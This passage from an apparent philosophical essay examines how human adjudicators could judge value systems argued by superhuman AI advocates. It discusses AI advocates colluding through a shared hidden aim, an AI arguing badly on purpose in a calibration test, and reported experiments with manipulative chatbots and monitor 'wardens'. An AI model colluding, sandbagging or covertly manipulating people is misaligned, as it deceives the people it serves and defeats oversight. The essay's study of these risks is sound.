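Still, the premise that moral claims have no independent check is too strong, because an adjudicator can test a new argument against convictions that hardly anyone doubts, such as that intense, pointless pain is bad. System P's advocate would do better to make a case that doesn't contradict this conviction than to attack it.

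A society's later approval of a value system would be weak evidence that it was right to admit it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people naturally think history has moved towards better values, because history produced the values they judge it by. If a society admitted System P and came to approve of it, its members would probably count the decision as moral progress.

### Why a mistake might last

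Unbreakable contracts and great distances would make an admission hard to undo. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues more generally that if a superintelligent AI's values are locked in, people must solve the relevant problems in moral philosophy before they build it. If its controllers can change its values, they can correct mistakes later, but whoever controls it first might use it to take over the world. A commenter suggests a middle course, in which the AI accepts only changes that many parties approve through a legitimate process.

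Hearings could follow the same model and grant shares that a later hearing could revoke, so whether an admission is permanent is partly a choice. But if shares were revocable, System Q's members would never be secure either.

People might also stop wanting to correct the mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest there might be ideas so potent that merely considering one makes a person likely to adopt it. Such an idea might then discourage any further change of mind, and they compare it to an "epistemic black hole". An opposing advocate could do little, because it would have to explain the idea to rebut it, and the explanation would itself be likely to persuade people. A published transcript would expose more people to the idea.

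Moorhouse and MacAskill give no example of an idea this potent, and experience with religions suggests that such ideas are rare at best. According to *Slightly super persuasion will do*, most religions have grown mainly through high birth rates, conquest or official adoption, because adults already hold beliefs that are hard to replace. An AI system could search through far more ideas than any missionary has, so the possibility that it would find one deserves some weight, but the argument for wrongful admission doesn't depend on it.

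### How the case for System P might go

System P's advocate would probably start by claiming that the punished minds feel nothing. The opponent may be unable to refute this directly, but it could ask System P's holders whether they would accept a share on condition that they punish only simple puppets, which everyone agrees feel nothing. A refusal would suggest that they want victims who might suffer. If they accept, there may be little left to object to. The question moves the dispute from the theory of consciousness, which the adjudicator cannot follow, to what the holders want, which she has some chance of judging. This approach fails if the holders have a plausible reason, unrelated to suffering, to prefer complex minds, and a superhuman advocate would be good at finding one.

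The advocate could also appeal to human fallibility, since people have often condemned others by mistake. A competent opponent should be able to rebut this fairly easily. An advocate could cite the same history in defense of any rejected value system, so it cannot show that rejecting System P is a mistake. People have also made the opposite mistake, such as tolerating slavery for centuries.

An advocate could appeal more subtly to moral uncertainty. Suppose the adjudicator admits a 1% chance that some harsh theory of justice is true, and on that theory each punishment is 1,000 times as valuable as a happy life. One percent of 1,000 is 10, so a simple expected-value calculation favours the punishments over happy lives. The adjudicator might never think of an equally unlikely theory on which each punishment is 1,000 times as bad as a happy life is good, but an opponent can point it out. The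 two theories then cancel out, and she returns to her ordinary judgment.

The adjudicator would find it harder to defend her own principles. In population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers of people, philosophers have proved that every theory has some implication that most people find unacceptable. Whatever principle she uses to exclude System P, a very capable advocate could probably find a case in which it gives a repellent answer and invite her to abandon it. The opponent can fairly reply that the alternatives have repellent implications too, but this may leave her unsure of every principle she has, and she might then give way to whoever argues last.

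Redescription is probably the easiest line of argument to block. System P's advocate might call the punishment "correction" and the minds "participants". If the opponent has access to the plans, it need only describe an hour in the life of one of these minds. That description would be concrete evidence, and the judges of the detective stories did better when they relied on such evidence.

### Applying again and again

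Even an opponent that wins every argument can't stop System P's holders from applying again. In the earlier illustration with invented numbers, System P had about a 4% chance of admission when the advocates were matched. If each hearing is independent with the same 4% error rate, the chance of at least one wrongful admission in *n* hearings is 1 − 0.96ⁿ. This chance first exceeds 50% at the 17th hearing and reaches about 56% by the 20th.

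A ban on new applications would disadvantage System Q, which had a 23% chance of admission per hearing in the same illustration and might need several attempts.

| Hearings allowed | Chance that System P gets in | Chance that System Q gets in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 23% |
| 3 | 12% | 54% |
| 8 | 28% | 88% |
| 20 | 56% | over 99% |

The sum of the chances of wrongly admitting P and wrongly excluding Q is lowest at about eight hearings, where the chances are 28% and 12% respectively. Anyone who thinks wrongly admitting P is much worse than wrongly excluding Q would allow fewer hearings.

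Real hearings would not be fully independent, and repetition matters less if errors have a common cause, as they may. Suppose there is a 10% chance that System P's advocate has found an argument that wins 40% of hearings, and a 90% chance that it has found no argument that works. The average error rate is still 4%, but 20 hearings now give only about a 10% chance of admission, because in most cases the advocate loses every hearing. Precedent would also lower the risk if later adjudicators deferred to earlier exclusions.

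The advocate would learn from each refusal what had failed to persuade, which could raise the chance of abhorrent values being admitted. If the error rate rose by one percentage point per hearing, from 4% to 23%, the chance of admission at least once in 20 hearings would be about 95%. The opponent would be learning too, so the error rate might not rise at all.

Limiting applications would not remove the problem, because holders of System P could change a detail and apply under another name. If the holders of each of twenty different abhorrent systems applied once, there would also be a 56% chance that at least one system was admitted.

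### If careful judges are persuaded, perhaps they are right

An adjudicator who changes her mind about System P may have learned something, and perhaps a value system that wins over careful adjudicators was never abhorrent. Stafford calls AI's persuasiveness a good thing in *Language models are persuasive*, and a Forethought article argues that philosophically reflective AI systems are more likely than the default course of events to get important moral questions right.

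A moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, would count the adjudicators' change of mind as evidence for System P only to the extent that true claims persuade them more often than false ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that moral truths would be very persuasive. An argument that would convince someone after millions of years of reflection may fail in a short conversation, which they compare to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. Presumably, an argument that succeeds in a month-long hearing might also fail after longer reflection. The realist can therefore say that the adjudicators were persuaded of something false even though they were careful.

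The objection is stronger if there are no such truths. On the simplest kind of subjectivism, one outcome is morally worse than another relative to a person if she prefers the other. Once the adjudicator stops minding System P, it is no longer abhorrent relative to her. It may still be abhorrent relative to everyone who was not at the hearing, and to the person she was a month earlier. This kind of subjectivism gives no reason to prefer her new opinion to theirs.

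More sophisticated subjectivists appeal to what a person would value after ideal reflection. On this view, an adjudicator could be mistaken about her own values, and a hearing could lead her away from them. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that this standard is much less definite than it looks. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would change him too. He now regards that change as brainwashing, but after reading the novel he would regard it as an insight into a better way of life. He needs to know whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel, and the standard doesn't settle that.

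Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the ideal procedure for idealising a person's attitudes. The facts about the world do not seem to single one out. If the choice depends on her present attitudes, she may be torn between several procedures, and she can't be wrong about the one she prefers. If it depends on her idealised attitudes, the definition is circular and too easy to satisfy, because someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could sincerely approve of the brainwashing. For the same reason, an adjudicator's sincere approval of the hearing that changed her mind would not show that the hearing was good.

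Carlsmith thinks that his possible idealised selves might disagree about a great deal, but that none of the remotely plausible ones would want to put his resources into torturing cats, so doing that really would be a mistake for him. System P resembles torturing cats much more than it resembles the questions on which those selves would disagree. If nearly every reasonable course of reflection leads an adjudicator to reject System P and one particular hearing leads her to accept it, she has good reason to suspect the hearing. Reasonable courses of reflection might well lead to different verdicts on System Q, so this test would be less informative there.

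A reader commenting on *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* attributes a stricter test to Vladimir Nesov. Under this test, a person's choice of values is legitimate only if she could also have arrived at it without ever meeting a superintelligence or a very strong persuader. The test would protect an adjudicator from manipulation, but it would also rule out any moral insight that people could learn only from AI.

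### When an equal opponent is not enough

An equally capable opponent can answer most of the arguments for System P. Having such an opponent would probably be enough to keep the system out if its holders openly planned to hurt minds that everyone agreed could suffer. It is a less reliable safeguard when the case depends on a fact that nobody can test.

The effects of two evenly matched advocates may also cancel only on average, rather than exactly as in the earlier illustration. Either advocate might find an argument that greatly moves one adjudicator but barely affects the next. Suppose the net effect varies from hearing to hearing with a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds. System P's average chance of admission is then about 18%, compared with 4% if there is no variation, even though neither advocate is more persuasive overall. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 6%. So if both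 advocates become more powerful, verdicts could become more erratic, and System P would benefit because its chance of admission starts so low. Nobody has measured this variation, and a panel whose members react differently would average some of it out.

The opponent also has to be trying to win. If training gave both advocates the same hidden aim, they could stage an impressive argument in which the opponent never made the decisive point. An adjudicator who could not find that point herself could not tell that it was missing.

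### Superhuman advocacy against System Q

The same abilities could get a harmless value system excluded. The adjudicator would already be disgusted by System Q, so an advocate against it would only have to sustain that disgust. The advocate could describe the remaking as suicide, or suggest that members consented only because their community expected it. It could also appeal to fallibility by citing practices that people tolerated for too long.

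In the illustration, when the advocates are evenly matched, the adjudicator has a 77% chance of wrongly excluding System Q and a 4% chance of wrongly admitting System P. If the advocate for exclusion leads by 3 in log-odds, the chance of wrongly excluding Q rises to about 99%. If the advocate for admission has the same lead, the chance of wrongly admitting P rises to 45%. On these numbers, wrongful exclusion is the more common error, but a superior advocate adds more to the risk of wrongful admission because that risk starts so low.

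The two errors also benefit different parties. System P's holders would gain their whole share if it were admitted, while excluding System Q would return its share to the pool, to be split among many parties. Most parties therefore have only a weak reason to pay for a campaign against System Q, but a party that already controls half of the pool has a much stronger one. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna worries most about this kind of imbalance, in which persuasive AI lets a few powerful actors dominate the "marketplace of arguments" that everyone else draws on. The adjudicator might then arrive at the hearing familiar with every argument against System Q and none for it.

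A wrongful admission looks worse at first than a wrongful exclusion. MacAskill's upper estimate is that giving System P 1% of all resources could lower the future's value by 11 percentage points. If the adjudicator wrongly excludes System Q, other people can put its 1% to good use, and the loss falls mainly on its members.

But an excluded minority might be right about what matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most likely way to a mostly great future, if such futures are rare, is for some people to find the correct moral view and trade with everyone else. This group could be a small minority, with perhaps as little as a millionth of all power. If an adjudicator excludes the group because its view repels her, the future could lose most of its potential value. Suppose the loss would be 90 percentage points. Excluding System Q would then lose as much value, on average, as admitting System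 P if there is about a 12% chance that Q's holders are this group.

Few people would put the chance that high for any single strange view, so wrongful admission is probably still the worse error in a single case. The comparison changes if adjudicators hear a hundred strange and harmless views and exclude most of them, because the correct view is much more likely to be among the hundred than to be any particular one.

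## May an adjudicator reject an argument she cannot answer?

An adjudicator who refused to change her mind would be safe from even a superhuman advocate. Suppose System P's advocate has argued for a week that the punished minds feel nothing. The adjudicator has found no mistake in the argument and cannot tell whether the opponent's technical objections are sound, but she still thinks the conclusion is wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether she may vote against System P anyway. If she may, she might also be allowed to vote against System Q, however good the case for it.

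### Being surer of the conclusion than of the premises

People already reject some arguments they cannot answer. The ancient Greek philosopher Zeno argued that nothing moves. Most people cannot say where his arguments go wrong, but they are right to go on believing in motion.

The philosopher G. E. Moore made a similar reply to sceptics who argue that nobody can know whether there is a world outside the mind. He was more certain that he had a hand than that every premise of the sceptic's argument was true, so he concluded that some premise was false. He thought he knew which one, but Jeremy Fantl notes in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018) that Moore did not much care where the argument failed.

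An adjudicator can consistently reject an argument without finding its mistake. If the premises of a valid argument are all true, so is the conclusion. Someone who is 99% sure that the conclusion is false must therefore be at least 99% sure that some premise is false, so her doubts about the individual premises must add up to at least 99 percentage points. If there are twenty premises, she can reach that total while thinking each one 95% likely to be true. If there are only three, she must have a doubt of at least 33% about at least one of them, so short arguments are harder to dismiss.

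Moore's reply gives an adjudicator less protection against System P than it seems to. She may be certain that it is wrong to punish minds by making them suffer, but P's advocate does not dispute that. The advocate argues that these minds feel nothing, and she is not nearly as certain that they feel anything.

She would do better to rely on a more cautious conviction, that it is wrong to create minds for punishment if there is a serious chance that they can suffer. The advocate then has to show that there is no serious chance. If its argument has twenty steps, each 95% likely to be right and independent of the others, there is only a 36% chance that all twenty are right. Even if she cannot fault a single step, she has good reason to think the risk remains.

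In her 1958 essay *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Elizabeth Anscombe gave a different reason for refusing to argue. She wrote that she did not want to argue with anyone who thinks it an open question whether to have an innocent person executed, because he shows a corrupt mind. Adjudicators who agreed with her could still hold a hearing over System P if they treated the wrongness of punishing innocent minds as settled and asked only whether System P would punish them.

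The same essay shows the risk of closing questions this way. Anscombe listed acts that the Hebrew-Christian ethic forbids whatever the consequences, and the list includes both killing the innocent and sodomy. An adjudicator who refused to reconsider anything on it would protect P's victims, but she would also condemn people who harm nobody.

### When a compelling case is weak evidence

An adjudicator may also resist an argument because she is easy to fool. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He then read other cranks, who were almost as convincing and contradicted one another. Most of them had to be wrong, so he concluded that his feeling of being convinced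 was worthless in this field and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

Alexander points out that this is correct Bayesian reasoning. The odds that a value system deserves admission, after the adjudicator hears a compelling case for it, are

odds after = odds before × (chance of so compelling a case if it deserves admission ÷ chance of one if it does not).

The term in brackets is the likelihood ratio. In the earlier example of convincing cases, the ratio was 12 for human lawyers and about 1.2 for AI advocates. If an advocate could make an equally compelling case for anything, the ratio would be 1, and hearing the case should not change the adjudicator's view.

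Suppose an adjudicator gives a system a 10% chance of deserving admission, which is odds of 1 to 9, and thinks wrongful admission is nine times as bad as wrongful exclusion. She should then admit it only if she becomes more than 90% sure, which is odds of 9 to 1. So she needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio above 81, and a brilliant speech from an AI advocate provides a ratio of only 1.2.

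The calculation includes the fact that she found the speech compelling but omits the evidence in it. Fantl argues that she should set that evidence aside if she has reason to think she cannot evaluate it. He uses David Christensen's example of a drug that makes 80% of people fail at logic puzzles. Someone who learns that she has taken it should become less confident in her answer, even if she is immune and her reasoning was perfect. An adjudicator who knows too little about the theory of consciousness to evaluate the argument is in a similar position.

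Fantl concludes that people can often keep their knowledge when they cannot find a flaw in an argument against it, if the argument relies on kinds of evidence they cannot evaluate reliably. He accepts the odd consequence that such an argument should move an expert more than an amateur, because an expert would probably have noticed a flaw. By the same principle, the adjudicator may not set aside an argument that relies on evidence she can evaluate. For example, she can judge whether people describing their own lives sound coerced, so she has to take interviews with System Q's members seriously.

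### Why she still has to listen

This reasoning may seem to make the hearing unnecessary. If she already knows that System P is abhorrent, she knows that any evidence in its favour is misleading, so she seems to have no reason to listen to it. Philosophers call this the dogmatism paradox and usually credit it to Saul Kripke. In Gilbert Harman's version, someone who knows that Tom stole a book seems entitled to ignore any later evidence that he did not. Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once it arrives, the person may no longer know that Tom stole the book, and so may no longer know that the evidence is misleading.

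Whether an argument the adjudicator cannot answer destroys her knowledge depends partly on whether she should have expected it. Fantl discusses a case inspired by Todd Dilling. A surgeon tells you that you have broken a bone in your wrist. Your employer then sends you to the company doctor, and on the desk you see your X-ray with a note that no fracture is visible. Normally, you would no longer know that the bone was broken. But if you had been certain that the company doctor would produce evidence like this whether or not the bone was broken, the X-ray should hardly change your mind.

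An assigned advocate is like that company doctor, because everyone knows in advance that it will make a compelling case. The adjudicator should instead give weight to evidence the advocate would have struggled to produce if its side were wrong.

The comparison fails in one important respect. The patient can rely on the surgeon's diagnosis, and Alexander on the archaeologists. If the adjudicator discounts everything the advocates say, she can rely only on what she thought before the hearing, which for both P and Q was mostly disgust.

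### Mill's case for an open mind

John Stuart Mill would object to much of this, but his argument about infallibility does not apply to an adjudicator who listens in public and then votes against System P. *On Liberty* (1859) argues that people who refuse to hear an opinion because they are sure it is false assume that they are infallible. Mill meant that they decide the question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not merely that they feel sure.

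In a passage less favorable to the adjudicator, Mill says that someone who cannot refute the reasons on the opposite side has no ground for preferring either opinion, and that the rational course is to suspend judgment. On this standard, she could not exclude System P until she could answer its advocate's argument.

Mill would also have doubts about the advocates. He praises the Catholic Church for hearing a "devil's advocate" before it declares anyone a saint, but he thinks people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them, and invent opponents only when no real ones exist. System Q has real believers, so he would presumably want to hear from them too, not just the AI system.

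Mill and Alexander disagree largely about how reliably argument leads to truth. Mill thinks that wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument", so he expects true conclusions to have noticeably better arguments in the long run. Alexander denies that a listener can rely on this in a field she does not understand. The experiments in which GPT-4o spread conspiracy theories about as well as it refuted them support Alexander, at least for single conversations. But Mill was writing about generations of debate, corrected by experience, so both could be right. A month-long hearing may be too short for the process Mill described.

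*On Liberty* makes a stronger case about bias. An adjudicator disgusted by System Q will tend to find faults in the case for it, including imagined ones. *Open mindedness as a corrective virtue*, a reply to philosophers such as Fantl, defends open-mindedness as a remedy for this tendency. Fantl himself accepts that, because of this bias, finding an apparent flaw may be only weak evidence that an argument is misleading.

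Suppose an adjudicator thinks she has found a flaw in 80% of the bad arguments for a value system that disgusts her, and in 70% of the good ones. If she was already 90% sure that an argument was bad, finding an apparent flaw should make her only 91% sure. She therefore has to give less weight to her own refutations, as well as to the advocate's eloquence.

### Convictions that were wrong

Mill thinks that assuming infallibility is most dangerous when people call an opinion immoral. He points out that the people who condemned Socrates and Jesus were probably sincere, and no worse than their neighbours. Laws against sex between men are a closer parallel to the case of System Q. In England, sex between men was a capital crime until 1861 and remained a crime, even between consenting adults in private, until 1967. Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against such punishment,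 but he never published it.

An adjudicator in London in 1785 who could not answer Bentham's essay against punishing sex between men could still reject it in three ways, each of which would leave the law unchanged. Like Moore, she could say that she is more certain that these acts are abominable than that all of Bentham's premises are true. Like Anscombe, she could say that decent people do not treat the question as open. Like Alexander, she could say that clever men can make anything sound reasonable.

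Fantl's principle does not permit the Londoner to dismiss Bentham's argument, because it covers only what people know, and her belief was false. But she would have thought she knew it. Fantl himself applies the principle to an argument on the other side. In 2016 the philosopher Richard Swinburne told the Society of Christian Philosophers that homosexual acts are wrong and that people should seek treatment. Fantl says that people today can know this is false without finding the mistake in Swinburne's argument. He is probably right, but the Londoner would have said the same about Bentham's. The principle describes what people may do when they know something, but it gives them no way to check whether they know it.

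Judges have sometimes been right to hold out against convincing arguments. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld a compulsory sterilisation law in Buck v. Bell. A law student who had researched the history of eugenics wrote in a comment on Alexander's essay that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for the policy. Only Justice Pierce Butler dissented. He gave no reasons, and the student concedes that Butler may just have been lucky.

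It would help to have a rule that supports Butler without supporting the Londoner. Distrusting arguments that resemble discredited ones doesn't achieve this, because opposing sides can both use the rule. Fantl quotes Josephine Ross, who observed that opponents of same-sex marriage appealed to the welfare of children, as opponents of interracial marriage had done. He finds this convincing, but he notes that opponents of abortion use the same method when they compare abortion to slavery. In a hearing, the rule would count against both systems, because people have wrongly claimed both that victims feel nothing and that members of a group consent.

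The length of an argument and the kind of premises it uses are better guides. A simplified version of the case against the English law has three premises: the men are willing, they hurt nobody else, and the law should not punish willing people who hurt nobody else. To be 99% sure that this argument is wrong, the Londoner must seriously doubt at least one premise. If she says that others are hurt, somebody can ask who and how. If she rejects the last premise, she has to say why the law should punish the men anyway. She may still uphold the law, but other people can now see her reason, which may be only disgust.

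System P's defence, by contrast, depends on a long technical argument that few people could check. The part of System Q's case about consent is short and ordinary, but the part about whether its members remain the same people is not.

### Could someone else judge the argument for her?

An adjudicator who cannot follow a moral argument might look for a moral expert, as a patient who cannot read an X-ray asks a radiologist. But people who need a moral expert lack the knowledge to recognise one, a difficulty Michael Cholbi described in 2007 as a credentials problem.

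Laypeople can identify experts in fields other than morality partly by their results. For example, anyone can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather. Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that morality seems to offer no such independent check. We can compare a supposed moral expert's verdicts only with our own moral judgments, which are what we wanted help with.

The adjudicator can test an adviser, as she can test an argument, against convictions that hardly anyone doubts. But passing that test is weak evidence that the adviser is reliable on System Q, because advisers who agree on the easy cases may disagree completely on the strange ones. An AI adviser could also learn which answers people expect on the easy cases and give them.

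A proof-checking program could do part of the adjudicator's work. It can confirm that every step of a formal argument follows from earlier ones, and mathematicians accept some proofs on this basis although no person could check them by hand. If P's advocate put its argument in that form, the adjudicator would no longer have to worry about an invalid step. She would still have to judge the premises, which might include the claim that only systems with a certain physical structure can suffer. A proof-checker cannot determine whether that claim is true.

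### Reasons for the people who have to live with the verdict

Even a reliable expert's judgment might not be enough, because a verdict has to be justified to the people it binds. Many political philosophers hold that coercion is legitimate only if it rests on public reasons, meaning reasons that the people coerced can understand and could reasonably accept. John Rawls gave the best-known account of public reasons. Neither disgust alone nor an argument that only a superhuman mind can check would qualify.

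Excluding System Q coerces its members, since others would stop them from using resources they could otherwise have claimed. Suppose an AI system has found a sound argument for excluding them, but no human can follow it. On the public reason view, the adjudicator may not exclude the members because of an argument they can neither examine nor reply to, even though it is sound.

Admitting System P would expose other minds to the worst kind of coercion. Nobody can justify anything to those minds, because they do not exist yet, but a person speaking for them could ask why the adjudicator is so sure that they will feel nothing. If she answered that an AI system had checked, that person could not examine her answer. So an argument that no human can check could not justify excluding System Q or admitting System P.

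The view therefore suggests a different default for each system. Where exclusion would coerce people who harm nobody, the adjudicator should admit the system unless she has understandable reasons not to. Where admission would put third parties at the mercy of a system's holders, she should exclude it unless she has understandable reasons to think they are safe. This improves on a general rule of trusting or distrusting arguments, which would treat P and Q alike.

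An opponent of System Q would respond that it has victims too, because remaking a member ends one person's life and creates another person, who never agreed to anything. The adjudicator cannot settle that without a theory of identity, but she can ask people who have already been remade. Their approval is not conclusive, since the remaking might have produced it, but it is still more than P's victims could offer before a verdict. Complaints from remade people would be strong evidence against System Q.

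If some moral truths are beyond human understanding, adjudicators who follow the public reason view will sometimes reject them. An argument they can't check could still give them a reason to investigate further or to look for a simpler version. Doing more than that would be hard to defend when the verdict may be irreversible and nobody affected by it can explain why it is right.

### Discounting, restating and waiting

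One compromise between accepting every unanswered argument and ignoring them all is to discount each argument according to the persuasive power of the advocate who makes it. To estimate the discount, organisers could have the same AI system argue for claims they know to be false and count how often it convinces people. Alexander ran a similar test by accident when he read rival cranks. But the advocate would have a motive to argue badly in the test so that people would trust it more in the hearing.

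Discounting also favours whatever the adjudicator already believes. If she discounts both advocates heavily, she decides the case on her disgust and System Q loses. She would do better to discount by subject, as Fantl's principle suggests, giving little weight to a theory of consciousness and full weight to evidence she can judge.

She could instead count only reasons that she can restate in her own words and check. That would stop an advocate from winning with a thousand-step argument. But accurate claims can mislead by leaving things out, so the opposing advocate would need a chance to supply what was omitted before a restated reason counts. Even then, the rule would work against System Q wherever its case depends on a difficult theory of identity.

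The remaining compromise is closest to Mill's advice to suspend judgment. An adjudicator who could not answer an argument would delay her verdict until somebody had answered it or people understood it better. This seems reasonable when an error would be permanent and a delay would do little harm.

But delay disadvantages System Q's members, who have no share while they wait. Their opponents could prolong the wait without winning the case. One argument that nobody could answer would be enough, and a superhuman advocate could have another ready whenever somebody answered the last. Any delay therefore needs a limit, however institutions arrange it, and the adjudicator still needs a rule for deciding once that limit is reached.

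The most defensible rule seems to combine parts of all these positions. The adjudicator may reject an argument she cannot answer if it depends on evidence she cannot evaluate and acting on it would expose others to serious harm. She should not reject an argument that rests on a few ordinary premises that have survived checking, even if its conclusion repels her. This rule excludes P and gives Q a reasonable chance. It gives no clear answer when a system might have victims and humans cannot judge the evidence about them on either side, so she would have to choose between the risk of excluding an acceptable system and the risk of admitting a harmful one.

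### What is left of the hearing

If the adjudicator may ignore brilliant arguments, the hearing's main purpose is to produce evidence that would be unlikely if the side presenting it were wrong. Suppose independent investigators would find willing, well-informed members in 90% of systems that deserve admission and 10% of those that do not. That finding has a likelihood ratio of 9 and would raise her estimate that System Q deserves admission from 10% to 50%. A second, independent finding of the same strength would raise it to 90%, the level at which admission starts to be worth the risk in the earlier example.

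The advocates would still be useful. They could work out which investigations to ask for, explain why a result matters and point out what the other side has left out. Eloquence would help them less, because the adjudicator would have decided in advance to give it little weight.

She would also have to be honest about which of her views could change. Fantl criticises people who pretend to have an open mind to influence others. In one example, an activist asks a man friendly questions about why a nearby black community is poor. The activist wants to change the man's stereotypes but has no intention of changing his own view. Fantl considers this manipulative, because people can reasonably want to be guarded with someone whose mind is closed to them.

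If an adjudicator had privately decided never to admit System Q but let its members describe their lives to her for a month, she would be treating them in a similar way. Fantl allows exceptions when the stakes are extraordinary, or when people such as unrepentant Nazis have lost their right to be treated honestly. But she could not assume that System Q's members had lost that right before examining them at the hearing.

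The adjudicator should therefore announce at the start which principles she will not reconsider and what evidence could change her vote. If she says that she will never allow anyone to create minds in order to punish them while there is a serious chance that those minds can suffer, System P's holders may decide not to take part. System Q's members would know from the evidence she lists which records to bring.

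## What could help adjudicators keep up?

Making the advocates equally persuasive does not narrow the gap between them and the adjudicator. Organisers could narrow it by restricting the advocates or helping the adjudicator. They could also change how she decides, so that her mistakes do less harm, or give her job to an AI system. Nobody has tried any of these remedies in a hearing over a value system, so every claim about how they would work there is an inference.

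| Remedy | Effect on the advocate-adjudicator gap | Evidence from people | Error it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, written argument | Narrows it | One experiment on length and speed | Both, unless the true case is long |
| Accuracy rules | Narrow it where someone can check the facts | Experiments on conspiracy theories | Both, for checkable claims |
| Assistant that flags manipulation | Narrows it for pressure, less for technical argument | Two experiments | Wrongful admission |
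| Independent panel | None, but averages out individual reactions | Experiments on debate | Depends on where members start |
| Second vote months later | None, but lets persuasion fade | Follow-up surveys | Wrongful admission |
| Trial share | None, but makes errors cheaper | None | Wrongful exclusion |
| Bars on practices | None, but leave less to decide | None | Both |
| AI judge | Could close it | None | Depends on the judge's values |

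### Limits on the advocates

When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the length and speed of an AI's replies, it was no longer more persuasive than coached debaters. In a hearing between two AI advocates, such a limit would mainly benefit the adjudicator. The limited AI made about a third as many claims, so she could check them all in about a third of the time.

Length probably matters more than speed. If the advocates argue in writing, the adjudicator can read and reread at her own pace, however fast they wrote. But a word limit might encourage advocates to pack more claims into each sentence, so organisers might do better to limit the number of claims that can count towards the verdict and to require evidence for each.

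As with limits on speaking time, the side with a true but complicated case is at a disadvantage. Each side could attach a long appendix for the other to examine, and the adjudicator could read only the points still in dispute. But an opponent could dispute everything, which would force the adjudicator to read the whole appendix.

Writing also removes faces and voices. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, imagines a charismatic avatar that can show people fake but realistic videos. In this scenario, half of people come to trust the avatar more than any other source, even though they know it may be lying. The essay gives only a 15% chance that this becomes possible well before AI systems can plan strategically over long periods, partly because humans presumably evolved to resist manipulation. It gives a 30% chance to an AI companion that, after months of contact, influences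 someone's opinions about as much as a charismatic partner would. That is a good reason to ban private conversations between advocates and adjudicators. The ban would have few drawbacks and would protect both P's victims and Q's members.

Accuracy rules would help too, since GPT-4o lost more than half its power to promote conspiracy theories when researchers told it to use only accurate claims. But listeners are poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so independent checkers would have to enforce the rules, and they would bring their own assumptions. *Risks from AI persuasion* warns that even careful efforts to ensure truthfulness may lock in existing biases. A checker with conventional views about personal identity might strike out the claim that remade members are still the same people, which would remove much of Q's case before the adjudicator heard it.

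It would be safer to enforce the rule only on questions where the evidence is settled, such as what the members signed. The rule would then not cover the claim that P's victims feel nothing.

### An assistant that warns of manipulation

An AI system can also watch a conversation on someone's behalf. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested this with 120 people who each made four decisions after talking to an AI: whom to hire, where to invest, which strategy to present to a board, and how much access to their computer to give a coding agent. In two of these decisions, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund that earned the broker a high fee.

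Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings. It could not block messages or see the other model's private reasoning, and participants could ignore it.

The AI achieved its hidden goal 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was largest for the investment (45 percentage points) and smallest for the hiring decision (19 points, which could be chance).

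The warden also made people more suspicious of honest help. When the AI had no hidden goal, participants with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those without one. In the hiring task, the warden too often flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it reinforced some people's fear of the worst case and flagged honest advice about average returns as potentially manipulative.

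If these changes carried over to hearings, adjudicators would make 35 fewer wrongful admissions in every 100 hearings over systems like P, and about 9 more wrongful exclusions in every 100 over systems like Q. If both errors were equally bad, the warden would be worth having unless systems like Q came up more than about four times as often as systems like P. That is quite possible, because strange value systems may be much more common than cruel ones.

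The benefit would probably be smaller in a hearing. The warden's most useful warning in the experiment was presumably that the AI was pushing for something, and an adjudicator knows from the start that both advocates are doing that.

A second experiment also found that warnings work, but its results raise doubts about how. In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot was scripted to manipulate them ten times. For example, it warmly described a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than the alternative, which got a single plain sentence. In some groups, a cartoon dog barked and showed a message whenever a separate AI model detected manipulation.

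| Help for participants | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Live warning | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Only the simple warning had a statistically significant effect. Neither making people write a reply nor briefing them beforehand on manipulative tactics added a clear benefit, so training adjudicators before a hearing may not help much.

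People who received the simple warnings followed the chatbot less but did not report being more aware of manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message, although they always had a button for doing so. Flattery was particularly hard to spot. Participants flagged it 4% of the time and followed the accompanying suggestion 77% of the time.

These assistants look for tactics, so they would help an adjudicator more with resisting pressure than with judging technical arguments. An assistant could point out that P's advocate keeps calling punishment "correction", but it would need to understand consciousness to say whether a proof about consciousness is sound.

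### Is the assistant another advocate?

If warnings can change an adjudicator's vote without improving her understanding, whoever builds the assistant that gives them can influence the verdict. Wachowiak and colleagues don't yet know whether their warden worked because of its advice or just because it was present, though their simulations suggest that the advice matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that a faulty monitor can steer people away from accurate information.

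Bias in the assistant would be especially harmful here because adjudicators are judging a value system, and Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a warden might be more suspicious of "specific value systems". If the assistant's developers found Q repellent, it might flag Q's advocate for appealing to emotion but treat the opponent's disgust as common sense. Organisers could test for this by giving the assistant identical arguments about different value systems and comparing how often it objects.

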